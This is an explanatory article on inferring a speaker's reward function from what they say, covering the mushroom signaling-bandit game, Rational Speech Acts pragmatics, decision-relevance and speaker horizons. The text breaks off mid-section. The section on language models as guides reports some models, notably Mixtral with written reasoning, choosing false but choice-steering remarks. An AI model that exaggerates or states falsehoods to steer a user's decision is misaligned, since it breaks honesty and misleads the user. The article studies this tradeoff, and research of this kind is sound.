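# Decision-relevant instructions: what a remark made for one choice reveals about a speaker's wider preferences

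## Background: rewards, features and learning from what people say

When people ask for something, they usually mention only the preferences that bear on the choice in front of them. A traveller looks at three flights and says "the JetBlue one", and a booking assistant (a person or a program) buys the ticket. The remark is enough to identify the flight because JetBlue operates only one of the three. A month later, the traveller has to fly again and leaves the booking to the assistant. This time the options are a direct JetBlue flight, a one-stop JetBlue flight at half the price, and a Delta flight cheaper than either. The earlier remark gives the assistant some reason to favour JetBlue, but the assistant can't tell from it how much extra the traveller would pay for the airline, or whether a stop matters.

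*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a study of flight requests, opens with a similar case, in which a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive. An assistant that looked only at the purchase might conclude that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered, since the traveller could have said "the expensive one" instead. It doesn't show what the traveller thinks about price, and they may well prefer cheap flights, all else equal, but have accepted the fare to fly JetBlue.

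### Features, weights and rewards

To ask what someone wants beyond a single choice, researchers need a way to write down a want. The usual one starts from features, the properties of an option that may affect how good it is, such as a flight's airline or a mushroom's colour. Each feature gets a weight, positive if it makes an option better and negative if it makes it worse. A reward function is a rule that gives every option a value, and in most of this work the rule is simply to add up the weights of the features the option has:

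R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here a is the option, φ(a) is a list with a 1 for every feature the option has and a 0 for every feature it lacks, and w is the list of weights. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Adding is a strong simplification. The formula can't represent a traveller who minds a stopover only on short trips, unless someone enters "stopover on a short trip" as a separate feature. But the simplification allows transfer, meaning that anyone who knows the weights can value an option they have never seen, as long as they can see its features.

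The learner uses these weights in a contextual bandit. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a game in which a player repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, without knowing the rewards at the start. In the contextual version, the options have visible features and the set of options changes from round to round. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, give the example of an animal that finds ripe yellow bananas good and rotten brown ones bad. If the animal links the reward to the colour rather than to a particular banana, it also learns something about the next banana.

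A bandit problem involves no planning. In the more general model, the Markov decision process, an action earns a reward and also changes the situation the player faces next, as in chess. A bad chess move can come from wanting the wrong thing or from failing to look ahead, and an observer has trouble telling which. In the bandits considered here, a pick has no effect on later options, so each round is a separate one-step decision. A bad pick therefore comes from a wrong belief about the weights or a random slip. This makes bandits convenient for studying how someone learns a reward from what another person tells them.

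### The mushroom world

Much of the theory uses one small invented world. In Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, a guide who knows about mushrooms advises a tourist who doesn't. Mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2; spots are worth +1, a solid surface 0 and stripes −1. The value of each kind is the sum of its two weights:

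| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| **Red (0)** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The tourist comes to a patch that has three different kinds and picks one. There are 84 possible patches, one for each way of choosing three kinds from nine.

The weights agree with what the papers report. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), which ran language models through the same game, lists "Spots are +1", "Red is 0" and "Green is +2" among the true things a guide could say. The 2022 paper gives 1.75 as the highest average reward a tourist can earn per patch, and the table gives the same figure. The best mushroom is worth 3 in 28 of the patches, 2 in 21, 1 in 25, 0 in 6 and −1 in the remaining 4, which adds up to 147 over 84 patches, or 1.75 per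 patch. (If stripes were worth −2, the average would be about 1.62.) A tourist who knows nothing and picks at random earns 0 on average, since the nine values cancel out.

The 2021 paper introduced the game under the name "signaling bandits". It used coloured shapes, and the mushrooms came slightly later. Liu and colleagues credit their version to a later journal article by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*.

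### Softmax choice

People don't always choose the best option, and they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The softmax rule is the standard model of this. It makes the probability of picking an option proportional to exp(β × value), so a chooser with a higher β picks the best option more reliably. For example, suppose a tourist who knows the weights is choosing from a patch with a striped green mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). With β = 0, the tourist ignores the values and picks each a third of the time. With β = 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. With β = 3, the value Sumers and colleagues give their listeners, the tourist picks the striped green mushroom 95 per cent of the time, and as β grows without limit, that probability approaches 100 per cent.

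### Inferring a reward from actions

If the guide never speaks, the tourist can only watch what the guide picks. Inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods for this case. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a known reward, whereas these methods infer the reward from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly good by the chooser's own standards. A typical method guesses a set of weights, computes how probable the observed choices would be under the softmax rule, and adjusts the weights to maximise that probability.

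The alternative to inferring rewards is to copy the behaviour directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the difference with an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A system that copies the expert learns which turns the expert took, while one that infers what the expert was trading off can also plan routes between places the expert never visited. Inferring rewards works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps model that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

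Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the expert faces a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom and takes the spotted red. The true weights explain that choice, but so would a weight of +2 on red and 0 on everything else, or +2 on spots and 0 on everything else. These three reward functions each favour a different mushroom in the patch from the softmax example. The true weights favour the striped green one, caring only about red favours the solid red one, and caring only about spots favours the spotted blue one, which is the worst of the three under the true weights.

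*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every pick is equally good to an indifferent chooser. Softmax helps a little to rule out indifference. An indifferent expert would have taken the spotted red mushroom only a third of the time, while an expert with the true weights and a high β would have taken it almost always, so the pick favors the true weights over indifference by about three to one. Softmax does almost nothing to separate a taste for red from a taste for spots.

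More data from varied patches would separate those two, but some ambiguity never goes away. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data, and work out how much this matters for different uses of the inferred reward. Part of this ambiguity is harmless in the mushroom world. Every mushroom has exactly one colour and one texture, so adding 1 to all the colour weights and subtracting 1 from all the texture weights leaves every mushroom's value the same and changes no decision. Doubling all the weights while halving β also leaves every choice probability unchanged, so an observer can't tell a strong preference from a mild one pursued with great care.

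The reason for the slips is also hidden from the observer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the softmax rule from two different models of the chooser. In one, each option carries a random bonus or penalty that only the chooser can see, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. In the other, the chooser benefits from being unpredictable and randomises on purpose. When their scales are matched, the two models give identical probabilities, so no record of choices can distinguish them.

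### The Rational Speech Acts framework

Speech gives the tourist a second source of evidence. A speaker is also choosing among options, only the options are now things to say, and a listener can ask of a remark what an observer asks of a pick: what would have made someone choose this one? The Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA) is the standard model of that question. It builds on the philosopher H. P. Grice's idea that speakers are trying to be helpful and that listeners work backwards from the words to the intention. It has three steps, where u is an utterance and w is the state of the world the speaker has in mind:

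1. Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)
2. Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))
3. Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is computed for every candidate and divided by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. P(w) is how likely each state seemed before anyone spoke, and ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The literal listener therefore does no more than rule out the states in which the utterance is false. The speaker chooses among utterances by softmax, using a utility U. In the basic model U is ln L₀(w | u), which is higher the more probability a literal listener would give to the true state after hearing the utterance. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker, favouring the states in which the speaker would have been likely to choose that utterance.

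The textbook example is "Alex ate some of the cookies", which most people take to mean that Alex left at least one, although the dictionary meaning of "some" allows for all of them. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the case with four cookies, three available words ("none", "some", "all") and no prior expectation about how many Alex ate. A literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and gives one, two, three and four cookies a probability of 0.25 each. If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four, "all" would lead the literal listener to the truth with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.25, so with β = 1 the speaker says "all" 80 per cent of the time and "some" 20 per cent. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true word, so the speaker always says it. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore weighs 0.2 for four cookies against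 1 for each of the other three numbers, and gives "all of them" a probability of 0.2/3.2, or about 6 per cent. For a more careful speaker, with β = 2, the figure falls to about 2 per cent.

On this account, the inference from "some" to "not all" is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on things outside the sentence. If everyone knows that Alex finishes any plate of cookies, the listener may still think that Alex probably ate them all. The number of cookies also matters. The same calculation gives "all" a probability of 11 per cent with three cookies on the plate and about 1 per cent with ten. Degen knew of nobody who had tested this prediction in detail. The inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said. People find "some" a less natural description of a small number when words like "two" and "three" are also available.

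Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a game closer to the flight booking, because the speaker has to single out one of three faces by naming a feature. One face has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker can say "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". People who hear "glasses" tend to choose the face with only glasses, since the speaker would have said "hat" for the face with both. In early experiments with geometric shapes, participants divided $100 of bets among the possible answers, and the model's predictions were close to the average bets. The games are good evidence that people reason about what a speaker could have said instead, but weaker evidence about how far they do so in ordinary talk, because the games are very restricted and allow only a handful of messages.

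Let w stand for the weights of a reward function. In the mushroom world, each of the six features can have any of five weights from −2 to +2, which gives 15,625 candidate reward functions. A literal listener who hears "spotted is +1" keeps the one-fifth of these functions in which that is true and learns nothing about colour. A pragmatic listener also asks why the guide mentioned spots when green and blue carry larger weights. The answer depends on the guide's aim, and a listener who misjudges that aim will also misjudge the weights. One possible aim, which basic RSA assumes, is to give the listener accurate beliefs. But a guide standing beside a tourist at a patch with no green mushrooms may care more about which mushroom the tourist picks.

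## Which features a helpful speaker mentions

A guide and a tourist stand at a patch of three red mushrooms, one spotted, one solid and one striped. The guide is allowed to tell the tourist the value of one feature. Colour generally affects a mushroom's value the most, but every mushroom in this patch is red, so knowing the value of red wouldn't help the tourist choose between them. A guide who wants the tourist to pick well will talk about spots or stripes instead.

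### Decision-relevance

An utterance is decision-relevant to the extent that it raises the reward the listener can expect from the choice at hand:

relevance(u) = Σ π(a | u, A) × R(a, w) − Σ π(a | A) × R(a, w)

Here A is the set of options, w is the list of true weights, and π(a | u, A) is the probability that the listener picks option a after hearing u. Both sums run over all the options. The second sum is what the listener would earn if the speaker said nothing. It is the same for every utterance, so it doesn't affect which utterance is best, and Sumers and colleagues leave it out of the model that came with the first version of the game.

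At the patch of red mushrooms, the true values are +1 for spotted, 0 for solid and −1 for striped. Before the guide speaks, a tourist who is a literal listener expects every feature to be worth 0 on average, since all weights from −2 to +2 seem equally likely. After hearing "spotted is +1", the tourist values the spotted mushroom at 1 and the other two at 0. With β = 3, the softmax rule gives them scores of exp(3) ≈ 20.09, exp(0) = 1 and exp(0) = 1, for a total of 22.09. The tourist therefore picks the spotted mushroom with probability 20.09/22.09 ≈ 0.909 and each of the others with probability 0.045. The expected value of the choice is 0.909 × 1 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.045 × (−1) ≈ 0.86. If the guide had said nothing, the tourist would have picked at random and earned 0 on average, so the remark raises the expected value by 0.86.

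The same steps work for any other remark:

| Utterance | True? | Picks spotted (+1) | Picks solid (0) | Picks striped (−1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted is +1" | yes | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.86 |
| "Striped is −1" | yes | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.46 |
| "Green is +2" | yes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| "Spotted is +2" | no | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The warning about stripes keeps the tourist away from the worst mushroom but leaves them to choose at random between the other two. The remark about green is true and concerns the feature with the largest weight in the table of values, but it doesn't help with this choice. The remark about spots helps the tourist most, even though it is false.

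"Green is +2" would be just as useless if all three mushrooms were green. The tourist would value each of them at 2, the softmax scores would all grow by the same factor, and the choice would still be random. The tourist would earn 2 on average with or without the remark, whereas "spotted is +1" would raise the average to 2.86. So a feature can carry a large weight and still be irrelevant to a choice because the options don't differ on it. For example, a traveller who hates a certain airport has no reason to mention it when every flight on the list avoids it.

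Informativeness, by contrast, measures how far an utterance narrows down the listener's beliefs, whatever those beliefs are about. Any true statement about one feature rules out four-fifths of the candidate reward functions, so the guide's six true statements are equally informative at every patch. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, a recent study of how to measure relevance, uses a similar notion called "epistemic utility", which depends only on what the listener believed before and after a reply. The study treats practical relevance separately.

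A feature isn't relevant just because it stands out. In a patch with a solid green, a spotted green and a solid red mushroom, the red one stands out, but hearing "red is 0" changes nothing for a tourist who already expected red to be worth 0.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea came out of game-theoretic pragmatics, which treats speaker and hearer as players with a common goal. *Game Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (Benz and Stevens, 2018) dates the field to the years after 2000 and names the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on conventional meaning as the most influential before then. According to *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003), Prashant Parikh had already used the measure in 1992 to explain some of what people imply.

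Van Rooy (also spelled van Rooij) argues that people ask questions because they have something to decide, and that the decision determines what counts as a good answer. Someone who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper usually wants one place, so a complete list of newsagents would be no better than the name of one.

Van Rooy considers two ways to measure the relevance of an answer. In his example, a person must choose among three actions without knowing which of three equally likely worlds she is in. Before she learns anything, the second action has the highest expected utility, 3. In the first world, that action has a utility of −2 and the first action has a utility of 4, so learning that she is there makes her switch and leaves her 6 better off. In the second world, the second action has a utility of 7 and is still the best, so learning that she is there doesn't change her choice. The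 standard measure in decision theory, the value of sample information, is therefore 6 for the first piece of news and 0 for the second. Van Rooy thought that news can also be relevant when it strengthens a choice, and his alternative compares the highest expected utility before and after the news. That gives 4 − 3 = 1 for the first piece of news and 7 − 3 = 4 for the second.

Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, objected that relevance in this tradition depends on the listener's beliefs, even though the speaker chooses the answer. Suppose an inquirer and an expert both think the station has Italian newspapers with probability 2/3 and the Palace with probability 1/3, so the inquirer plans to go to the station. The expert then learns that both places have them. If the two probabilities are independent, the standard measure gives "At the Palace" a score of 1/3 because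 it changes the plan, and "At the station" a score of 0, even though either answer gets the inquirer a newspaper. Van Rooy's alternative measure avoids this problem here because it gives both answers 1/3.

Benz's broader point still holds. A tourist who hears "blue is +2" expects a much better meal than before, and only someone who knows the true weights can see that the remark has done harm. The formula above accounts for this by using the listener's beliefs to determine what the listener picks and the speaker's knowledge to determine what that pick is worth.

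A helpful reply may not answer the question. Benz imagines someone in Berlin who wants to take the next train to Potsdam and asks where to buy a ticket. One possible reply is that there are no ticket inspectors on the trains today, which doesn't answer the question but helps the person take the next train. Decision-relevance is therefore harder to apply outside a game, because the speaker has to guess which decision the listener is really making.

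### Three simulated speakers

In the 2021 paper, Sumers and colleagues turned these ideas into three speakers who know the true weights and choose their words by softmax. They differ only in the utility they assign to an utterance:

1. The belief speaker uses ln P(w | u), the standard RSA utility, and wants the listener to have accurate beliefs.
2. The action speaker finds the best option, a*, and uses ln π(a* | u, A), which is higher the more likely the listener is to pick it.
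3. The combined speaker uses Σ π(a | u, A) × R(a, w), the listener's expected reward. This is the measure in the table of red mushrooms.

The paper illustrates the three speakers with the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who cared only about informing would have no more reason to mention an oncoming car than a passing cloud. The action speaker would say something like "Cross after that car passes!" The combined speaker might say "Look both ways!", which leaves the decision to the friend and also helps at the next street.

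The action speaker takes into account only whether the listener picks the best option, while the combined speaker also strongly favours the second best over the worst. One patch in the simulations is equivalent to a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The action speaker gets the listener to the spotted red mushroom 74 per cent of the time, and the combined speaker only 63 per cent. But the combined speaker does more to steer the listener away from the blue one, so the listener earns slightly more with it, 0.482 against 0.456.

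Most earlier experiments could not have distinguished these speakers, because they used reference games like the one with the three faces, in which the listener must find a single target. Sumers and colleagues recreated such a game within their own by giving one object a large reward and the other two nothing. The speaker could choose among several labels, two of which were true of the target. All three simulated speakers behaved identically. They always chose at random between the two true labels, and led the listener to the target half the time.

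In a reference game, knowing the state of the world means knowing which object to pick, so a speaker who improves the listener's beliefs also improves the listener's choice. A remark can't be true but useless, like "green is +2" at a patch of red mushrooms, or false but useful. People's success at such games is therefore weak evidence for the view that speakers aim at accurate beliefs. The paper mentions one study, Qing and Franke (2015), that supports the view that speakers aim at actions.

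### Exaggeration

The three speakers behave differently once every option has some value of its own. Sumers and colleagues tested them on all 84 possible patches, allowing one remark per patch from a menu of 30 (six features, each with five possible values). They measured how often the remark was true, how often the listener picked the best option, and how much the listener earned in that patch. To test whether the remark would also help elsewhere, they measured what the listener would earn on average across all 84 patches after hearing it. The speakers in the first three rows below sometimes choose a worse remark, while those in the last two always choose the remark with the highest utility.

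| Speaker | True remarks | Best option picked | Reward at this patch | Reward across all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1.00 | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 0.33 | 0.772 | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.742 | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Action, no slips | 0.458 | 0.942 | 1.63 | 0.690 |
| Combined, no slips | 0.488 | 0.942 | 1.67 | 0.710 |

The two speakers who care about the listener's choice more than double the reward at the patch, and about two thirds of what they say is false. Some of these falsehoods arise because the speakers choose their remarks partly at random. Only six of the 30 possible remarks are true, so a speaker who picked entirely at random would say something false four fifths of the time. At the patch of red mushrooms, 36 per cent of the combined speaker's remarks are about colours when β = 2, the paper's setting. Most of these are false, but none of them affects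 the choice. The speakers who never choose a worse remark by chance still say something false slightly more than half the time, partly because a truth and a falsehood often serve the listener equally well and they choose between them at random.

One reason a falsehood can beat every true remark is that the listener sometimes picks at random. The false remark "spotted is +2" earns 0.99, while the true remark "spotted is +1" earns only 0.86, because the stronger claim makes a random pick less likely. If the listener always took the option that looked best, the true remark would do just as well at that patch.

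The other reason is that the guide makes only one remark, and it may take several true ones to single out the best mushroom. Take a patch with a solid red mushroom (0), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). "Blue is −2" leaves the tourist choosing between the two red ones, "striped is −1" leaves the solid red and the spotted blue, and "solid is 0" adds no information. A true remark therefore gives an expected reward of at most −0.50, compared with −0.67 for silence. The false remark "solid is +2" raises it to almost 0, and it would still beat the true ones if the tourist never chose by mistake.

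At other patches, however, a tourist who believes that solid mushrooms are worth +2 will pick badly. The drop from the fourth column to the fifth shows the size of this loss. The combined speaker falls from 1.28 to 0.522, slightly below the belief speaker.

When speakers make no slips, the two choice-minded speakers are also better teachers across all patches than the belief speaker, which aims only to inform. They score 0.690 and 0.710, against 0.539 for the belief speaker. A third of the belief speaker's remarks are "red is 0" or "solid is 0", which are true but never change what this listener does. Sumers and colleagues also found that both choice-minded speakers become more truthful when they consider a wider set of options.

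### How people trade truth against relevance

People don't talk like any of the three. To find out what they do, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, the later journal article by Sumers and colleagues, gives the speaker a utility with two parts:

U(u) = λ × relevance(u) + (1 − λ) × truth(u)

A true remark scores +1 for truth and a false one scores −1. In the standard RSA model, a false remark has a utility of minus infinity, so no amount of usefulness can make up for it. With a finite penalty, usefulness can outweigh falsehood, depending on the weight λ. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's reward.

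In both experiments, participants played the guide. In the first, they chose freely from the 30 remarks. In the second, they saw a patch and a ready-made remark, and as Liu and colleagues describe it, moved a slider between saying the remark and staying silent. Many of the remarks in the second experiment set the two values against each other. "Red is +1" is false, but it helps at a patch where the best mushroom is a spotted red and the worst a striped blue. "Spots are +1" is true, but it does harm at a patch where the spotted mushroom is blue. Some participants had instructions that stressed truth, some had instructions that stressed the tourist's choice, and some had neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a computer formalisation of the article on the website of its co-author Robert Hawkins, lists the values of λ that best fit each group:

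| Instructions | Free choice of remark | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stress truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stress the tourist's choice | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Participants in every group gave some weight to both truth and the tourist's reward, even when their instructions stressed one over the other. Those given neutral instructions were more willing to say something false the more it would help the tourist.

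The fitted weights also show how much exaggeration to expect. A speaker who makes no errors will prefer a false remark to a true one only if the extra reward, multiplied by λ, is larger than 2 × (1 − λ). At the patch of red mushrooms, exaggerating the value of spots earns only 0.13 more reward, so λ would have to be above 0.94. No group's λ is that high, so all of them should say "spotted is +1". At the patch where no true remark singles out the best mushroom, "solid is +2" earns 0.50 more than the best true remark, so a speaker will prefer it if λ is above 0.80. In the free-choice experiment, only the group whose instructions stressed the tourist's choice has a λ that high. A speaker with the neutral group's λ of 0.55 would need an extra 1.64 to prefer a false remark, which is nearly as much as the 1.75 that a perfectly informed tourist averages.

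The heavy exaggeration in the simulations thus comes mostly from leaving truth out of the utility. λ is not a fixed trait of human speakers, since it changed with the instructions and differed by 0.20 between the neutral groups in the two experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the second experiment had no true and helpful remark available as an alternative, only silence.

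In the first experiment, participants also favoured remarks with positive values more than truth and relevance could explain, so Linglib includes a small penalty for remarks with negative values. A guide with this habit will praise spots more readily than warn about stripes, even when the warning would help as much.

Outside the game, the most common departures from literal truth are small. People asked for the time often round it to a multiple of five minutes, but they give the exact time if the person asking is setting a watch. The rounded answer is slightly false but easier to use, and speakers stop rounding when the difference matters to the decision.

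Protecting their reputation is another reason for speakers not to depart from the truth much further than rounding does. Altay and Mercier (2020) ran two online experiments with 801 participants and reached the conclusion in their title, *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*. The tourist in the mushroom game never meets the guide again and can't hold a lie against them, so the game may well overstate how readily people lie to be useful.

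### Language models as guides

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave seven language models the guide's role: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, and two versions each of Llama 2 and Mixtral, from before and after training on human feedback. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Training on human feedback made the models' remarks more often true and more often helpful. Llama 2's remarks went from 41 to 59 per cent true and from 51 to 74 per cent helpful, and Mixtral's went from 63 to 91 per cent true and from 61 to 72 per cent helpful. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered made the trained Mixtral's remarks more often helpful (83 per cent) but less often true (57 per cent). Of its false remarks, 81 per cent helped the tourist, up from 48 per cent. Reasoning about what the tourist would do seems to have led the model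 to the same exaggerations as the simulated speakers.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not make this trade. Nearly everything they said was true, with or without written reasoning, and about 90 per cent of it helped. Their results show that a truthful guide can nearly always find something useful to say. With a listener whose β is 3, "green is +2" or "blue is −2" does at least as well as any false remark at 61 of the 84 patches. A false remark beats every true one at the other 23.

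When choosing between making a ready-made remark and staying silent, GPT-4 Turbo with written reasoning was much stricter about truth than people were. Its λ was 0.06 under neutral instructions, compared with 0.75 for people. It reached 0.75 only when the instructions explicitly allowed it to lie, and then 44 per cent of the remarks it agreed to make were true, down from 94 per cent. The pattern was similar when Liu and colleagues replaced mushrooms with houses and restaurant dishes.

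These differences affect how a listener should interpret such a model's statements. A guide with a λ near 0 who says "Spotted is +2" is reporting on spots, while a guide with a λ near 1 may mean only that the tourist should take the spotted one.

### Speakers who say more than the choice needs

People regularly mention more than a choice requires, such as when they ask for "the small blue cup" and there is only one small cup on the table. In *When Redundancy Is Useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) found that speakers often add a colour when the size would have been enough, but add an unnecessary size much less often. Speakers add more colour words when the objects in view are more varied, and when the colour is unusual for the object, as with a blue banana.

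Their explanation is that words don't fit objects perfectly. People can disagree about whether a cup is small, but they rarely disagree about whether it is blue. Suppose that a size word fits the right objects to degree 0.8 and the wrong ones to degree 0.2, and that for colour words the figures are 0.99 and 0.01. A speaker wants the small blue cup from a table that also holds a large blue cup and a large red cup. A literal listener who hears "the small cup" picks the right one with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 67 per cent. For "the small blue cup", the degrees of fit multiply to give 0.792, 0.198 and 0.002, and the probability rises to about 80 per cent because "blue" nearly rules out the red cup.

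Suppose the speaker wants a small red cup, and the other two cups are blue, one small and one large. If the speaker says "the red cup", the listener already chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, and adding "small" raises that only to 99. A speaker therefore has less reason to add an unneeded size word than an unneeded colour word.

On this account, much of what looks like surplus is decision-relevant for a listener who can make mistakes, though an ideal listener wouldn't need it. But the account also weakens the link between mentioning a feature and caring about it. A speaker who says "blue" to help the listener find a cup may have no opinion about blue. Likewise, a traveller who says "the JetBlue one" may be using the airline to identify a flight they want for some other reason.

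Listeners seem to know that speakers differ in this respect. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally takes "tall" as a sign that there is also a short one, and looks at the tall cup sooner when a short cup is present. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review two eye-tracking studies in which this inference disappeared. Grodner and Sedivy (2011) told listeners that the speaker had an impairment affecting language, and the speaker kept giving redundant descriptions and calling things by the wrong names. Gardner and colleagues (2021) found the same result when listeners were told nothing about an impairment and had only the speaker's behaviour to judge from.

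Redundancy may not have been the only cause, since the speakers in both studies also misnamed objects, and the speaker in the later study sometimes said too little. But both studies show that listeners stop drawing inferences from a speaker's choice of words once they doubt that the speaker had a reason for it.

Listeners apply similar judgement to what a speaker leaves out. In a study by Fairchild and colleagues (2020), which Wu and Cai also describe, a speaker looks into a refrigerator and says "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants asked to explain the omission attributed it to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for non-native speakers as for native ones.

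So helpful speakers tend to mention decision-relevant features, but they don't always, because they also care about truth, like to make positive remarks and often add words that make an option easier to find. A listener should therefore treat a mention as some evidence that the feature matters, and give it less weight when the speaker talks redundantly. Silence is harder to interpret. At the patch of red mushrooms, the tourist learns nothing about green from a guide who doesn't mention it, because no sensible guide would have brought it up there. But if the guide warns about stripes and doesn't mention spots, the tourist has some reason to doubt that spots are worth much, since a remark about valuable spots would have helped more.

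## How many future decisions the speaker has in mind

A guide helping a tourist choose from a patch of red mushrooms does best to talk about spots or stripes. "Green is +2" is useless for that choice, but it may help more over the rest of the day if the tourist will go on alone to pick from other patches. Sumers and colleagues describe this difference with the horizon H, the number of decisions, counting the current one, that the speaker intends a remark to serve.

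### The formula

Suppose the tourist will visit H patches. The guide sees only the first and speaks only once. The remark's value at the first patch, U_present, is the tourist's expected reward there, which is the first sum in the formula for decision-relevance.

The guide can't see the later patches but knows how likely each possible patch A′ is, and can average over them:

U_future(u) = Σ P(A′) × [expected reward at A′ after hearing u]

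If each later patch is an independent draw from the same distribution, the tourist's expected total is U_present + (H − 1) × U_future. Dividing by H gives the average per patch:

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

With H = 1, the second term disappears and only the patch in view counts. With H = 4, that patch has a quarter of the weight. As H grows without limit, its weight approaches zero, and the guide speaks as if teaching about mushrooms in general, with no particular patch in view. Sumers and colleagues treat H as a measure of the listener's autonomy, from close supervision at H = 1 to complete independence as H grows.

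*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the model that doesn't divide by H. This doesn't change which remark is best, but it does change how often a softmax speaker chooses it. Without the division, the differences between remarks' scores grow with H, so a speaker with a longer horizon makes fewer mistakes simply because the scores are larger.

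### Planning horizons and discounting

In reinforcement learning, "horizon" usually means the number of steps over which an agent collects rewards, and so how far ahead it has reason to plan. Many models instead use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with γ = 0 is "completely myopic" and pursues only its immediate reward. Because a pick at one patch has no effect on the next, a tourist could be that short-sighted and lose nothing. The tourist's planning horizon is therefore one step, however large the guide's H is.

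The two ideas share some arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates an old result that an endless task with discount factor γ is equivalent to one that stops at a random time, continuing after each step with probability γ. If the guide thinks the tourist will go on to another patch with probability γ each time, the expected number of patches is 1/(1 − γ), and replacing H with that number gives the right ranking of remarks. The ranking depends only on the expected number, so the best remark is the same for a tourist who is equally likely to visit one patch or seven as for one who will certainly visit four.

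Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study planning horizons. They show that a learner with few demonstrations can do better by assuming a shorter horizon than the expert's true one, because a longer horizon allows more complicated behaviours, which makes overfitting easier. They recommend estimating the horizon together with the reward. In a bandit, the expert doesn't plan, so their method would have no planning horizon to estimate, but the speaker's horizon would still affect what the speaker says.

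### Instructions and descriptions

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. An instruction such as "take the spotted red one" is a partial policy, because it settles what to do in only some situations. In the model, a literal listener takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. Any given mushroom appears in 28 of the 84 patches, so an instruction helps in a third of them.

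A description such as "green is +2" gives partial information about the reward function, and the tourist has to work out the choice from it. It affects the choice in the 63 of the 84 patches that have both green and non-green mushrooms.

When the guide can see the patch, an instruction is hard to improve on, because the guide has already compared the mushrooms and only has to pass on the result. At H = 1, instructions yield the maximum of 1.75 per patch. Descriptions yield almost as much, 1.67 if the guide makes no errors, because with only three mushrooms one feature is often enough to identify the best.

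Instructions do much worse at a patch nobody has seen yet. A tourist told to take a mushroom worth v gets v a third of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other eight kinds, which are worth −v/8 on average. The average reward is therefore v/4. The best instruction, "take the spotted green one", earns 0.75, compared with 0.96 for "blue is −2" and 1.28 for "green is +2".

### From the spotted red mushroom to green

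Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly error-free speaker at a patch where the best mushroom is a spotted red one. When the speaker considers few future decisions, its instructions and descriptions all steer the listener to that mushroom. As the number of future decisions grows, the speaker switches first to "blue is −2" and then to "green is +2", although the patch has no green mushroom.

The same sequence appears at a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). With the listener's β at 3, the formula gives these values:

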